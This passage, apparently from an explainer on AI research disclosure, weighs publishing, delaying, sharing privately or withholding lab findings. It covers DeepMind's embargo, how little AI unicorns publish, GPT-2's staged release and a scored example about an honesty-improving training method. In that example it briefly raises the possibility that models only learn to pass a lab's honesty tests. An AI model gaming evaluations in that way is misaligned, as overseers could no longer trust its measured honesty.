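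Commercial secrecy can harm outsiders more, because a company may hide results that embarrass it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

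Some of the withheld work wouldn't have helped a rival build anything. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, it included research showing Google's models performing worse than others and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. A blog post, joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting tides Google DeepMind reportedly slows research publications to sharpen competitive edge*, gives the company's reply that researchers learn early under the rules what they can publish, and that DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Publishing that many papers doesn't address the complaint about which research DeepMind withholds.

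The chief executive of the startup Iris.ai objected that such restrictions would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Someone who wants capabilities research to slow down might see that as a benefit, but the missing test results are a loss on either view.

Google was also slow to publish safety information about a product. At an international summit in 2024, it had promised to publicly report its models' capabilities and risk assessments. But Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page version three weeks later. A lab can check its motives by asking whether it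 would withhold the same result if it had no competitors. Withholding an embarrassing test score fails this check, because publishing the score wouldn't make anyone else's AI more dangerous.

#### How much companies published in 2026

The introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that frontier labs "are disclosing less". A July 2026 study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford counted papers from 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of more than $1 billion. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 52.4% of them had never led a research paper. In 2025 the 317 companies led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or about 0.1%.

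These figures exaggerate the secrecy. ScienceNet's report on the same study (2026) points out that the count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now present their work. It also leaves out Google and Meta, which aren't private companies. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told ScienceNet that what matters is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its claims.

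AI companies have little commercial reason to publish their ideas. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, contrasts them with drug companies, which can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody pays Google for it, according to the ethicist Mohamed Abdalla.

### Could it go to chosen parties only?

Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it shared the model with research groups at four institutions. Cornell researchers studied whether people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. In the Cornell study, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the largest version already public. The small difference suggested little added risk, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI also published the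 legal agreement it used so that other labs could copy the arrangement.

Staged release gave the field some practice before the stakes rose. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also released its Grover model in stages, approved of the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Cottier's findings on publicity partly support his doubt.

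Labs can share safety findings with rivals more easily than they can share new training methods, because fixing a dangerous fault doesn't help a rival much in the race. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. The clearest benefit of sharing came in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found similar intrusions.

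METR and Redwood Research described the weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems only after OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards. Researchers handle software flaws in much the same way, and the approach suits a finding that an attacker could follow as exact instructions.

Most sharing between rivals still depends on goodwill, and the White House Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits. A private arrangement also leaves out researchers the lab doesn't know or doesn't like, and they may be the most likely to find a fault.

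### Choosing, and noticing a mistake

| Choice | When it makes sense | Signs that it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | Others will soon find the idea, or it helps safety much more than capabilities | Rivals quickly build stronger models with it, and few safety researchers use it |
| Publish later | A few months would let defenders prepare or let the lab finish testing | Nobody uses the delay to prepare, or others publish first |
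| Share with chosen parties | Outsiders need to test the idea, but rivals would gain a lot from it | The idea reaches a rival, or researchers who were left out find an obvious fault once they see it |
| Withhold | The idea mainly helps capabilities, others are far from finding it, and few people know it | Several labs turn out to have it already, or the lab's own models fail in a way that outsiders could have predicted |

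A lab is more likely to notice that it published too much than that it published too little, because it can see a rival's new model but not the experiments that outside researchers would have run. One remedy is for the lab to write down at the start when it expects others to find the idea, and to review the decision on that date, or sooner if a rival publishes something similar.

### A method that makes models more honest and cheaper to train

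Suppose a lab finds a training method that makes its models lie less often about their work and also cuts the cost of training by a fifth. The same budget now buys 1.25 times as much training. At the rate RAND reports, algorithmic progress would take about 2.6 months to produce the same gain.

The method helps both safety and capabilities, so the lab should first try to separate the two effects. If the honesty comes from new training examples and the saving comes from a shorter training schedule, the lab can publish the examples and keep the schedule private.

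Rival frontier labs could use the method immediately, since they have the chips. We assume for now that few people know the method and that it will stay secret until someone else finds it. If the lab withholds it, outside researchers can't check whether the models have become more honest or have only learned to pass the lab's tests. But the lab could let a few trusted groups, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, test the method privately.

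To compare the options, the lab can score each one relative to complete secrecy, which scores 0. The numbers here are invented:

- Publishing earns 6 points once, because outside researchers find faults in the method before other labs adopt it. Until the date when others would have found it anyway, publishing also earns 2 points a month from more honest models elsewhere and loses 3 a month because rivals can train more cheaply.
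- Private testing earns 4 points once for finding faults and costs 2 to arrange. It also earns half a point a month from the testers' further research and loses a quarter of a point a month through the risk of a leak.

If others would find the method after *T* months, publishing therefore scores 6 − *T* and private testing scores 2 + *T*/4.

| Choice | Others find it in two months | Others find it in two years |
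|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Publish | 4 | −18 |
| Share with chosen testers | 2.5 | 8 |

With two months to go, the lab should publish. Rivals will soon have the cheaper training anyway, and outsiders can find any faults before every lab uses the method. With two years to go, the lab should share it only with the testers, because publishing would give rivals the saving for 22 months longer. Publishing and sharing only with the testers score the same when *T* is about 3.2 months.

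The two-year answer depends on how much the lab values more honest models elsewhere. If they were worth 4 points a month instead of 2, publishing would score 30 and be the best choice in both cases. Christiano and Habryka had a similar disagreement about RLHF, and better forecasts of when others will find an idea wouldn't settle it.

The chance of a leak also matters. If the lab expects the method to reach all its main rivals within three months, then *T* is 3 even if nobody would discover it independently for two years. Publishing then scores 3 and private testing 2.75, so the lab might as well publish. It can release its honesty tests immediately whatever it does with the method, because they let other labs measure how often their models lie without making those models cheaper to train.
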